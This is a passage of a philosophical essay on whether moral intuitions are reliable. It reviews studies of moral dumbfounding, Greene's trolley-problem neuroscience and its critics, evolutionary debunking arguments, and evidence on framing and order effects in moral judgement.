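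Royzman and his colleagues then interviewed 28 other students. Of these, 21 condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen of the 21 appeared dumbfounded, because at some point they chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 later said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

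Some of these students also gave reasons that the interviewer did not address, such as that the siblings *could* have been hurt. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, so "no harm was done" is a poor answer to someone who thinks Julie and Mark were reckless.

In a third study, the researchers looked for people who really had no reason to condemn the siblings. Only 14 of 53 students accepted both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said the act was not OK. In interviews, one of the four changed her mind about the siblings, another changed her mind about harmless acts, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

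### Reasons people have and reasons they use

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that someone can agree with a reason without having based their judgement on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend John adds that the beach will be crowded because there is a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", although the crowds were not why he decided against it. Similarly, when people who condemn Julie and Mark agree that the relationship will suffer, they may be agreeing only because a researcher has suggested it.

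The researchers therefore counted a principle as someone's reason only if the person also mentioned it before hearing the arguments against it. In later studies, they also asked people who appealed to harm about boxing and contact sports, to check whether they applied the principle elsewhere. In the largest study, with 502 people, 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Royzman's method, which excludes everyone who endorsed a relevant principle, left 84 people, of whom 9 were dumbfounded. The new criteria left 345, of whom 69 (20%) were dumbfounded.

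The question about sports is too demanding. Someone can consistently think that it is wrong to risk a family relationship for an evening's fun but fine to risk a broken nose at rugby. So 20% may be too high. But even with Royzman's stricter method, some dumbfounding remained in the larger sample, although nobody interviewed those nine people to see whether they would change their answers.

Other evidence suggests that dumbfounding is real but not the usual response. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and found that people admitted having no reason 17% of the time and simply declared an act wrong 9% of the time. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested people in China, India and a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries. Among 181 Indians, 18% were dumbfounded about Julie and Mark, 11%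 about Heinz, and 26% about a version of the footbridge case. So stories that aren't about sex can also leave people without reasons.

Intuitionists don't need Royzman to be right. If people can know some moral truths without inferring them, we would expect them to run out of reasons sometimes. Ross could give doubters no proof that promises create duties, but that doesn't show he was reporting a gut reaction. But a student who condemns the siblings because she expects them to be unhappy has inferred her belief from a prediction, so it isn't an intuition in Huemer's sense. Only the dumbfounded minority seem to be relying on an intuition, and the interviews don't show whether the siblings' behavior seemed wrong to them on reflection or just disgusted them.

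### Quick reasoning

In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that Haidt underestimates reasoning because he looks for it only in conscious deliberation. If a driver hits a cyclist, we want to know whether he did it on purpose, whether he was looking at his phone, and whether he could have stopped. We can take all of this into account in a second or two and be unable to say afterwards how we did it. May thinks this is still reasoning, because we formed a moral belief on the basis of other beliefs.

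He also thinks there is little evidence that mere feelings change people's moral judgements. In some well-known experiments, people who judged wrongdoing while sitting at a dirty desk or near a bad smell seemed to condemn it more harshly. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of many such experiments in 2015, the average effect was small, and it disappeared once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

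The disagreement is partly about words. Haidt called intuition a kind of cognition but denied that it was reasoning, since he used "reasoning" for a process with conscious steps. But May's evidence counts against the idea that moral judgements are simply flashes of disgust. Speed also doesn't show that people aren't thinking. Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, found that people rated actions faster and more extremely when judging whether the actions were morally good than when judging whether the actions would be good for themselves. They could switch between the two from one moment to the next, so their quick moral responses depended partly on which question they were considering.

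May's view might seem to threaten intuitionism from the other side, because if people unconsciously infer that the surgeon would act wrongly, their belief seems to need inference to justify it. Whether it does depends on what the unconscious process involves. If the mind merely processes information about causes and intentions, as the visual system processes information about light, the intuition may not depend on any earlier justified belief. But if people tacitly believe a principle, such as that one may not use a person as a mere means, and infer their verdict from it, the intuitionist should say that they know the principle, rather than the verdict, without inference.

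### Greene's experiments

The psychologist Joshua Greene agreed with Haidt that feelings drive many moral judgements but thought that reasoning drives others. For *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), he and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people as they answered questions about some 60 dilemmas. In "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge case, someone directly inflicts serious harm on a particular person. In others, like the switch case, the harm is less direct. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion and less in parts associated with working memory. People who approved of the harm in personal dilemmas also took longer to answer than those who condemned it.

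Greene concluded that the thought of pushing a man off a bridge to save five people sets off an emotional alarm, which people have to override to approve of the act. He linked the alarm to deontological judgements, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good, and linked reasoning to consequentialist judgements.

The timing evidence turned out to be weak. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and his colleagues reanalysed it and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. One was about an architect who wants to push an unpleasant boss off a building. People quickly reject this, but no serious theory recommends it, so we can learn nothing about consequentialism from their speed.

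A better test came in 2008, when Greene and his colleagues had people watch a stream of digits and press a button at every 5 while they thought about the dilemmas. This "cognitive load" slowed people down when they gave consequentialist answers, but not deontological ones, so the consequentialist answers seem to have taken more effort. However, people gave consequentialist answers no less often under load, although we might have expected distracted people to override their gut reactions less often.

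Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the theory more directly in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). They asked people to answer each dilemma twice. The first time, people had to answer almost at once while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little chance to reason. The second time, they could think for as long as they liked. If Greene was right, people who ended up approving of the sacrifice should often have started by rejecting it. But most of them had approved of it from the start. This suggests that approving of the sacrifice can be as much of a gut reaction as rejecting it.

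In 2012, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues pointed out that Greene's dilemmas do not separate whether an answer is consequentialist from whether it is intuitive. In the footbridge case, most people find the consequentialist answer counterintuitive. But when a harmless lie would spare someone a great deal of pain, most people find it obvious that one may lie, so a deontologist who refuses is resisting an intuition. When Kahane's team scanned people considering both kinds of case, the differences in brain activity mostly corresponded to whether an answer was intuitive, not whether it was consequentialist.

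Greene has since revised his view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepted that De Neys had made a compelling case against describing moral judgment as a contest between a fast process and a slow one, but he still thinks there are two processes. His best evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that connects emotion to decisions. In a 2007 study, these patients were much more willing than others to approve of sacrifices like the one on the footbridge. So emotion seems to contribute to the common verdict that pushing the man is wrong, even if people can reach the opposite verdict without much thought.

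### From the laboratory to the footbridge

Greene and Peter Singer have used this research to argue that we should not trust our intuitions against pushing the man. Selim Berker objects in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that dismissing these intuitions as unreliable because they are emotional just assumes that emotions mislead us about morality. Huckleberry Finn's feelings, for example, kept him from reporting Jim, and they were a better guide than his principles.

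Greene and Singer also have a more careful argument:

1. People's intuitions against pushing the man respond to the fact that the killer uses physical force at close quarters.
2. Whether someone kills in this way is morally irrelevant.
3. If an intuition responds to a morally irrelevant factor, we should not trust it.
4. So we should not trust our intuitions against pushing the man.
5. The thought that five deaths are worse than one does not respond to any such factor.
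6. So we should rely on that thought instead, and conclude that it is right to push him.

Greene and other colleagues supported the first premise in 2009 by varying how the man falls. When someone had to push him by hand, 31% of people approved, compared with 63% when the killer stood far away and opened a trapdoor with a switch. Approval seemed to depend on whether the killer moved him with their own muscles. Distance did not explain the difference, because 59% approved when the switch was on the footbridge itself. Touch did not explain it either, because only 33% approved of pushing him with a pole.

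Singer's explanation, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), is that for most of human history people could only kill one another at close range, for example by hitting, pushing or strangling. Those who felt a strong aversion to this kind of violence would have got on better in small groups. Killing someone by flipping a switch wasn't possible, so people didn't evolve a similar aversion to it. Singer thinks that once we see this, we should stop treating our reaction as a guide to what is right, since it can't matter whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

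### Berker's reply

Berker's objection concerns the second premise. No brain scan shows that physical force is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer believe it because it seems obvious when they think about it, so they rely on a moral intuition to discredit other moral intuitions. Once we have the second premise, the neuroscience adds nothing. We could learn that people respond to physical force by asking them about trapdoors, and the argument would be the same whichever part of their brains was active when they answered.

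The fifth premise is also a moral claim, so a brain scan can't settle it either. Someone who thinks it matters *how* the five are saved will say that a judgement based only on numbers ignores something relevant, which is as bad a fault as responding to something irrelevant.

Greene answered in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that science can still contribute to such an argument. Suppose psychologists discover that juries convict black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence. To conclude that something is wrong with the verdicts, we also need the premise that race is irrelevant to guilt, but nobody disputes that. The surprising part is the discovery about juries. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees when asked that it doesn't matter whether the killer uses his muscles or a motor, but experiments showed that this difference affects our judgments.

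That is a fair answer to the charge that the experiments add nothing to the argument, though these experiments are surveys, not brain scans. It doesn't refute Berker's main point, because the argument still depends on a moral intuition, even if that intuition is widely shared. An intuitionist can readily accept that one good intuition may defeat another.

We also can't tell from the argument which verdict to give up. If physical force is irrelevant, pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor are equally right or equally wrong. People who condemn the push but approve of the trapdoor must then be wrong about one of them, and it might be the trapdoor. Perhaps the distance and the machinery stop them noticing that they are killing somebody. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make these cases famous, concluded in 2008 that the bystander in the switch case must not turn the trolley either.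 About four in ten people in Greene's study condemned even the trapdoor, so physical force can't be their only objection.

May suggests that many attempts to discredit moral judgements with psychology face a similar difficulty. Factors that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as a bad smell, have little influence, while factors with a large influence, such as whether someone meant to cause harm, usually look relevant. Physical force is one of the better candidates for a factor that is both influential and irrelevant, but it affects judgements in only a narrow range of cases. It could not explain why people condemn the government that manufactures evidence, since the officials need not use physical force on anyone.

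### Trusting only formal intuitions

Intuitionists can also use what we know about distorting influences to judge which intuitions are more reliable. In *Revisionary intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) thinks that abstract, formal intuitions are often the most reliable. For example, it is hard to see how selfishness or disgust could have led anyone to believe that "better than" is transitive. He would therefore prefer such intuitions to most intuitions about particular situations, even if this means revising much of common-sense morality.

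Formal intuitions don't by themselves tell anyone what to do, but they can cause trouble for people who already have moral views. Huemer gave an example in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009). Mary works in a prison where torturers are giving electric shocks to two prisoners, whom we can call Ann and Bob. She can't stop the torture, but there are two dials she can turn. The first increases Ann's pain by one unit and reduces Bob's by two. The second increases Bob's by one and reduces Ann's by two. If each prisoner starts with ten units of pain, the results are:

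| What Mary does | Ann's pain | Bob's pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Turns the first dial | 11 | 8 |
| Turns the second dial | 8 | 11 |
| Turns both | 9 | 9 |

Many deontologists think we may not hurt one person to spare another a somewhat greater pain. Suppose Mary can turn two dials. The first would hurt one prisoner and spare another a somewhat greater pain, and the second would do the same with the prisoners' roles reversed. These deontologists should say that turning either dial is wrong. But turning both leaves both prisoners better off, so surely Mary may do that. This conflicts with a formal principle that if each of two acts is wrong, whether or not one also does the other, then doing both is wrong. Huemer thinks the principle is more trustworthy than the ban on hurting one person to help another.

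A deontologist can reply that it isn't wrong for Mary to turn the first dial if she is going to turn the second as well, because Ann will then end up with less pain than she started with. If so, the formal principle doesn't apply. This reply seems natural, although it means that whether Mary wrongs Ann now can depend on what she does a minute later.

The example also shows how much Huemer still needs ordinary intuitions. Mary can't draw any conclusion from the formal principle without also assuming that pain is bad and that she may make both prisoners better off. These assumptions are about as likely to have evolutionary causes as the ban on harming people. Philosophers have doubted formal intuitions too. Larry Temkin argued in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than" might not be transitive, partly because transitivity conflicts with people's judgements about long series of cases.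 Huemer would say that we should give up those judgements rather than transitivity, but Temkin's doubts do not seem to come from emotion or self-interest.

### Trusting universal benevolence

If Street's evolutionary argument works, it threatens all our evaluative judgements. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer sort intuitions by their origin. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), they argue that at least one escapes this threat: Sidgwick's principle that we should give as much weight to anyone else's good as to our own.

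Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer set three conditions for putting the most trust in an intuition. It must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must agree with it independently, and there must be no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track the truth. The intuition that we should favour our own children fails the third condition, since parents who felt this way would have left more descendants. So does the view that each of us has most reason to pursue his own good. Sidgwick found this view as rational as universal benevolence and could not decide between them, so the evolutionary argument would settle a question he left open.

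Universal benevolence, by contrast, seems hard to explain by natural selection, because an animal that cared as much about strangers as about its own young would have few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we accept the principle because we can reason. Reasoning evolved because it helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but it also lets us do advanced mathematics, which can't have helped them much. Perhaps it lets us grasp moral truths too. They add that thinkers in several traditions, including the Confucian, Jewish and Christian, arrived at similar ideas of impartial concern.

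A critic could explain the principle without supposing that anyone grasped a truth. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and companions, and a general habit of treating like cases alike. Someone who has both may extend the concern to strangers because he can't find a difference that justifies leaving them out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that this is how reason leads us to the principle. But then the principle starts from a concern that evolution gave us.

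Kahane turns this into a dilemma in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but we also need to know what is good for people. Utilitarians say that suffering is bad, and our belief that it is has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind being injured soon died. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit an intuition, we must give up the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence will then give us no reason to prevent anyone's pain. If it isn't enough, the intuition that we should favour our own children may survive too.

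De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that we don't need to trust an evolved intuition about suffering, because anyone in agony is directly aware of how bad it is. This is plausible, and it is hard to see how a father could say anything similar about his special duty to his daughter. But a man in agony learns only that his agony is bad for him. He needs a further step to conclude that a stranger's agony gives him a reason to act. If he takes that step because it seems right on reflection, the father can say the same about his duty to his daughter.

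## Do wording and order effects show that moral intuitions are unreliable?

People's moral judgements sometimes change with the wording of a story or with what they read just before it, though someone who trusts what seems right on reflection probably assumes that it would seem right however the question was put. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compared relying on an intuition to taking a thermometer at random from a box of good and bad ones. He thinks that anyone who knows about these findings needs some support for every moral belief they hold.

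### Killing one or saving five

In 1996 the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about the switch case in two wordings, one describing pulling the lever as saving the five people and the other as killing the one. Everybody knew that five would live and one would die. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the wording was about saving. Petrinovich and O'Neill also changed the order of their stories, which affected answers about the switch only when the stories before it were similar.

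Wording and order effects are both framing effects, in which people's judgements change because of a difference in presentation that has no bearing on the right answer. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was about to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% of people preferred the safe programme. Only 22% of a second group preferred it when told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome.

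*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative wordings. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' answers differed on average by half a standard deviation. If answers form a bell curve, about 69% of one group would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the difference to 0.22 standard deviations, which would put about 59% above the other group's average.

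About 85% of the results in the main analysis came from the disease story or close variants of it, so the average may not generalise well to other moral questions. The disease story is also an odd test of moral intuition, because someone can prefer one programme without thinking it would be wrong to choose the other. Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her survey of the evidence for roughly this reason, and also leaves out Petrinovich and O'Neill's results.

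### Philosophers are not immune

Philosophers who use invented cases have often replied that the participants in these studies were amateurs. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) points out, this "expertise defense" is easy to test, since researchers can give experts the same questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) and found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

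*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) compared the judgments of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read the switch case and one other, in which somebody either pushes a man in front of a runaway boxcar or drops him in front of it through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

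People who read about the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2. Those who read about it second, after condemning a push or a drop, rated it less favorably, at 4.2. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

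Professors who specialised in ethics showed no sign of being less swayed by order than other philosophers. Among the ethicists, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, so we can't conclude that they were more easily swayed than their colleagues. In a version of the disease story, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question mentioned deaths, and 32% did when it mentioned people saved.

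Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. In 2022 they reported that the ethicists did slightly better in some cases but still showed some of the biases. So expertise may help a little, but not enough for philosophers to dismiss these studies as irrelevant to their own intuitions.

Other studies varied who performs the act. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz found in 2008 that 90% of people thought it permissible for "John" to pull the lever, but only 65% thought it permissible for "you". In 2013 Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found the reverse among philosophers, of whom 64% thought it permissible for John and 89% for themselves. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this difference is morally irrelevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's. That might explain why someone judges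 the two cases differently, but it doesn't easily explain why self-knowledge would make philosophers more lenient and other people stricter.

Order effects might also be a sign of good reasoning. According to *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell cite these same experiments as evidence that people change their moral opinions to make them consistent. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to push a man to his death may notice that pulling the lever also kills a man, and adjust her view of the lever to match. This would explain why order affects verdicts about the lever more than verdicts about the push. But someone who was simply being consistent should reach the same pair of verdicts whichever case she read first, and many people apparently would not.

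### The same question a week later

People may also change their moral judgments when the question stays the same. Paul Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, about six cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again about a week later, changing only the characters' names. In an average case, 49% of people gave a different rating the second time. Most of these changes were matters of degree, but 14% of people switched sides, typically moving more than three points on the seven-point scale.

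When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants a third time, those who had changed their answers before were *more* likely than others to change them again. If they had first changed their answers because they thought of a good argument during the week, we would expect them to stick to their new view. Less than a fifth of the changes came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the cases.

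Some of this may be carelessness, since people who answer questions online for a dollar don't always think hard about them. And 46% of participants never changed sides on any of the six cases. Still, a philosopher who rejects a theory because of her verdict on one such case should probably check whether she reaches the same verdict a week later.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Framing effects are only part of Sinnott-Armstrong's case. He gives five grounds for distrusting a moral belief:

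- *Self-interest*: a landlord finds it obvious that landlords may keep deposits.
- *Disagreement*: other people, who seem just as sensible, believe the opposite.
- *Emotion*: a juror is too angry to consider whether the defendant had an excuse.
- *Illusion*: the belief depends on how somebody described the case.
- *Suspect origins*: people hold the belief because it once helped some group to gain power, or their ancestors to have children.

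He thinks these problems are so common that they cast doubt on moral beliefs in general. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, sets out his 2011 version of the argument in twelve steps. In a shorter form, it runs:

1. Informed adults have good reason to think that a large share of moral beliefs are false.
2. If you have good reason to think that a large share of the beliefs in some class are false, you should think that any particular belief in the class is quite likely to be false, unless you have reason to put it in a more reliable class.
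3. You are not justified in holding a belief if you should think that it is quite likely to be false.
4. So an informed adult is justified in holding a moral belief only if she has reason to put it in a more reliable class.
5. If she has such a reason, she has something from which she could infer the belief.
6. So no informed adult is justified in holding a moral belief independently of whether she could infer it.

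He calls people "informed" if they know about the evidence. His examples of uninformed people are children and medieval peasants, so his argument allows that a peasant's belief that cruelty is wrong may have needed no inference, even though ours does.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that all our moral beliefs need support, not that they are all unjustified. But if the regress argument is sound, inferred moral beliefs must ultimately rest on moral beliefs that are not inferred, and his conclusion leads to scepticism.

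### How often does framing change a verdict?

A large share of moral beliefs may well be false, but a framing effect can look much worse than it is. Suppose 100 people rate an act from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right), with 4 as neutral, and we could find out what each of them would say under both wordings:

| Number of people | Rating under "save" | Rating under "kill" |
| --- | --- | --- |
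| 55 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The average falls from mild approval to mild disapproval, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. This is larger than the average effect that McDonald and her colleagues found even before their correction. Yet only five people in a hundred have switched from approval to disapproval. The rest approve less or disapprove more, but they haven't contradicted themselves about whether the act is right.

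Demaree-Cotton looked at the percentage of people who gave each verdict instead of at averages. If 90% of people call an act right under one wording and 20% do under another, she infers that 70% would have changed their verdict if they had read the other version. She collected studies that used explicitly moral questions and reported usable figures. The significant effects ranged from 4% to 40% and averaged about 20%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if we should assign it a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton thinks a belief with an 80% chance of surviving a change of frame is probably reliable enough to start from, though she admits that her intuition about this is not strong.

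Her figure may overstate how many errors come from framing. If someone would approve of an act under one wording and condemn it under the other, one of those verdicts is presumably right. So if people meet both wordings equally often, a 20% chance that their verdict depends on the wording means about a 10% chance that the wording leads them into error.

But the difference between groups could also understate the problem. McDonald and her colleagues object that it does not show how likely any individual was to change their answer. If 60% of people approve under one wording and 40% under the other, at least 20% would have answered differently, but in principle everyone could have, if all the people who approve under one wording condemn under the other. In practice, telling people that the story was about "you" pushed philosophers one way and other people the other way, so a survey that mixed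 the two groups might have found no effect.

Outside the laboratory, several influences may act on us at once. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of changing my judgment, the chance that at least one would change it is about 49%. Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody knew whether framing effects combine this way. A stable intuition can also be false. For example, a slaveowner's belief that some people are fit only to serve might survive any change of wording.

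So the experiments do not establish an error rate for moral beliefs. They mostly concern cases that psychologists and philosophers designed to be difficult, and Demaree-Cotton cites evidence from outside ethics that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. It is hard to imagine a wording that would make an ordinary person approve of torturing a child for fun. But McDonald, Yin and colleagues argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) that these effects would be a problem for moral judgements even if they were as small as Joshua May believes. How much error we can tolerate depends on what is at stake, and a doctor with one ventilator and two patients should want more than an 80% chance of being right.

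### Do the frames change what people think is happening?

Thomas (2008), in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions*, argues that wording often affects people's moral judgements by changing what they believe about the facts. A person who reads about "killing the one" may think more about his death, or imagine more harm coming from it. If so, she could remove the bias by getting the facts right. This would not turn her moral intuition into an inference, because she still could not derive a moral conclusion from those facts alone.

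The psychologist David Mandel has a similar explanation of the disease story. He suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" as meaning at least 400. The safe programme would then really be better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that even experts on framing, who should know that the numbers are exact, show the effect. People's answers also moved closer to an even split on the second of two similar stories, although the words meant the same as before. Thomas's proposal may be right about some cases, but it doesn't easily explain why reading about the footbridge case would change people's beliefs about the lever case.

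### What counts for and against an act

In most of these experiments, participants judge what someone should do or whether an act is permissible, and Ross never thought we could know this by intuition. If a change of wording makes the one death or the five lives more vivid, people may weigh them differently while still thinking that both matter. Unstable verdicts of this kind don't threaten the principles he claimed to know.

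James Andow tested this defence in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (2018), a series of experiments on whether framing changes people's views about which features of a case are morally relevant. He concluded that his results were not enough for a strong defence of intuitionism, but that the burden of proof now lies with critics who think these intuitions are as susceptible to framing as verdicts are.

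Other experiments are less encouraging. In 1996 Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who lies to Kathy about a possible serious defect in the car he is selling her. When people first read a version in which Nick and Kathy are strangers, 88% later rated the lie as worse between friends. When the version about friends came first, only 66% did. These people seem to have disagreed about whether friendship matters, not just about how much it matters.

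The cases philosophers read may also affect the principles they endorse. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, and either 62% or 46% agreed, depending on which cases they had read first. They did not replicate this result in 2015, but in that study 32% of philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said that it was *better* to harm someone face to face, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

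Ross could reply that neither of these principles is on his list. He claimed that lying counts against an act, not that lying to a friend counts more. Most of his principles are also much more obvious than anything in these studies, so they may be more stable. But this reply defends only the principles. An intuitionist who argues from a verdict about a particular case still has to worry about framing.

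### Is a moral belief like a glass of wine?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that if informed people should think many moral beliefs are false, they should also doubt each particular one. He gives the example of being handed a glass of wine in California, where you know that 60% of the wine on sale was made locally. If you know nothing else about the wine, you should think there is a 60% chance that it is Californian. You would need more information to reasonably think otherwise, such as that it came from a shop that sells mostly Italian wine. Tasting it and getting the impression that it is Californian doesn't help unless you know something about wine. He thinks a moral intuition is like the impression of an inexperienced taster.

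Hermann objects that nobody has this kind of distance from her own moral beliefs. She believes, for example, that it is wrong for a state to build a wall to keep refugees out. She thinks it would be absurd to say she knows nothing about this belief except that it is one of her moral beliefs, because it is bound up with what she feels and does. She also points out that there are no statistics about how many moral beliefs are true, as there might be about wine, and that philosophers don't even agree about which beliefs count as moral.

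The lack of statistics is a real difficulty, since it's unclear what number to start from. Every belief also falls into many classes. The belief that it is wrong to torture children for fun is a moral belief, but it is also a belief about pointless cruelty, and hardly anyone disputes beliefs of that kind. Hermann's complaint about distance is less convincing. A man who feels strongly about immigration and acts on his views every day can still learn that people with his upbringing nearly always share them, and then reasonably ask how likely he is to be right.

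Hermann's deeper objection is that some moral beliefs are beyond doubt. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she thinks we can make sense of a mistake only against a background of things we don't question. A person can be wrong about the age of the earth, but not about whether the earth existed before she was born. Similarly, Hermann thinks a morally competent person cannot be mistaken about whether it is wrong to torture a child for pleasure. Someone who doubted that would have no moral standards left for settling the question. Hermann imagines that if somebody in a conversation said such torture is wrong and then added a reason, that we should never treat people merely as means, the others would wonder if they had misheard.

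This describes well how people treat such beliefs, but it doesn't support intuitionism, as Hermann recognises. On her view, these beliefs need no justification, so it is a mistake to ask whether they have the non-inferential kind. A realist will also want to know whether the beliefs are true. The duellists could not make sense of doubting that a man must defend his honour, and a slaveowner might have thought that anyone who questioned his right to own people had lost all moral standards. If we can say they were mistaken, a belief can be beyond doubt for everybody in a community and still be false.

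### Would non-moral beliefs survive?

If Sinnott-Armstrong's principle about classes is right, it should also apply to beliefs outside ethics. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* attributes order effects in both moral judgement and ordinary classification to the first item making certain features of the next one stand out. Someone who has just looked at a row of stools might be less willing to call a beanbag a chair. But we don't conclude from this that we need an argument before we can believe that an ordinary dining chair is a chair.

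Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that people make few mistakes about chairs. On his principle, we should doubt a belief only if a large share of the beliefs in its class are false, and most beliefs based on sight are true. We have also learned when our eyes are likely to mislead us, as when we compare the lengths of two lines that end in different arrowheads. So the argument does not obviously lead to scepticism about everything.

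The principle about classes is more awkward when we apply it to philosophy. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything, so a large share of philosophical beliefs must be false. The principle is itself a philosophical belief, and Sinnott-Armstrong asks us to accept it largely because of what seems right about the wine. He could reply that judgements about simple cases of probability are much more reliable than philosophical beliefs in general. That is probably true, but an intuitionist can say the same about the judgement that it is wrong to torture children for fun.

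### Removing a doubt

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that we have reason to trust our belief that torturing children is wrong. The belief is uncontroversial, doesn't serve our interests, and stays the same whatever mood we are in. He thinks it is justified, but only because we know these things and could infer the belief from them.

Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow object to this last step in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* (2013). Information that removes a doubt may restore a belief's original justification. The juror believed that the courtroom wall was green, but once an usher mentioned the tinted lamps, she had to stop relying on how it looked. Suppose a second usher explains that the tinted lamps are in the corridor and the ones in the courtroom are ordinary. The juror can then go back to believing that the wall is green because it looks green. She does not infer its color from the lamps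 being ordinary, since a white wall could have ordinary lamps too.

Demaree-Cotton makes the same point about framing. If I learn that wording seldom affects judgements like mine, I may infer that my intuition about the trolley is justified, but not that it is wrong to turn the trolley. The information only removes a reason for doubting what already seemed true to me.

This works well for evidence that a particular influence is absent. It is less clear that it works for some of the evidence Sinnott-Armstrong has in mind. If I know that 95% of uncontroversial moral beliefs are true, and that this one is uncontroversial, I can infer that it is probably true. The juror would be in a similar position if the second usher had told her that nearly every wall in the building is green. That would give her a separate reason to believe that this wall is green, as well as removing her doubt about the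 lamps.

An intuitionist can accept that such a reason would justify the belief by inference, but deny that only a reason of that kind could answer the doubt. Someone worried about framing can reword the case, read it again after a different one, and come back to it in a week. If it still seems wrong to her to kill the healthy patient, she has found no sign that the wording was responsible. She may now need to know this to keep trusting her intuition, though someone who had never heard of framing effects would not. But the stability of her answer doesn't explain why the killing is wrong, and her reason for believing that it is wrong can still be that it seems so when she thinks about it.
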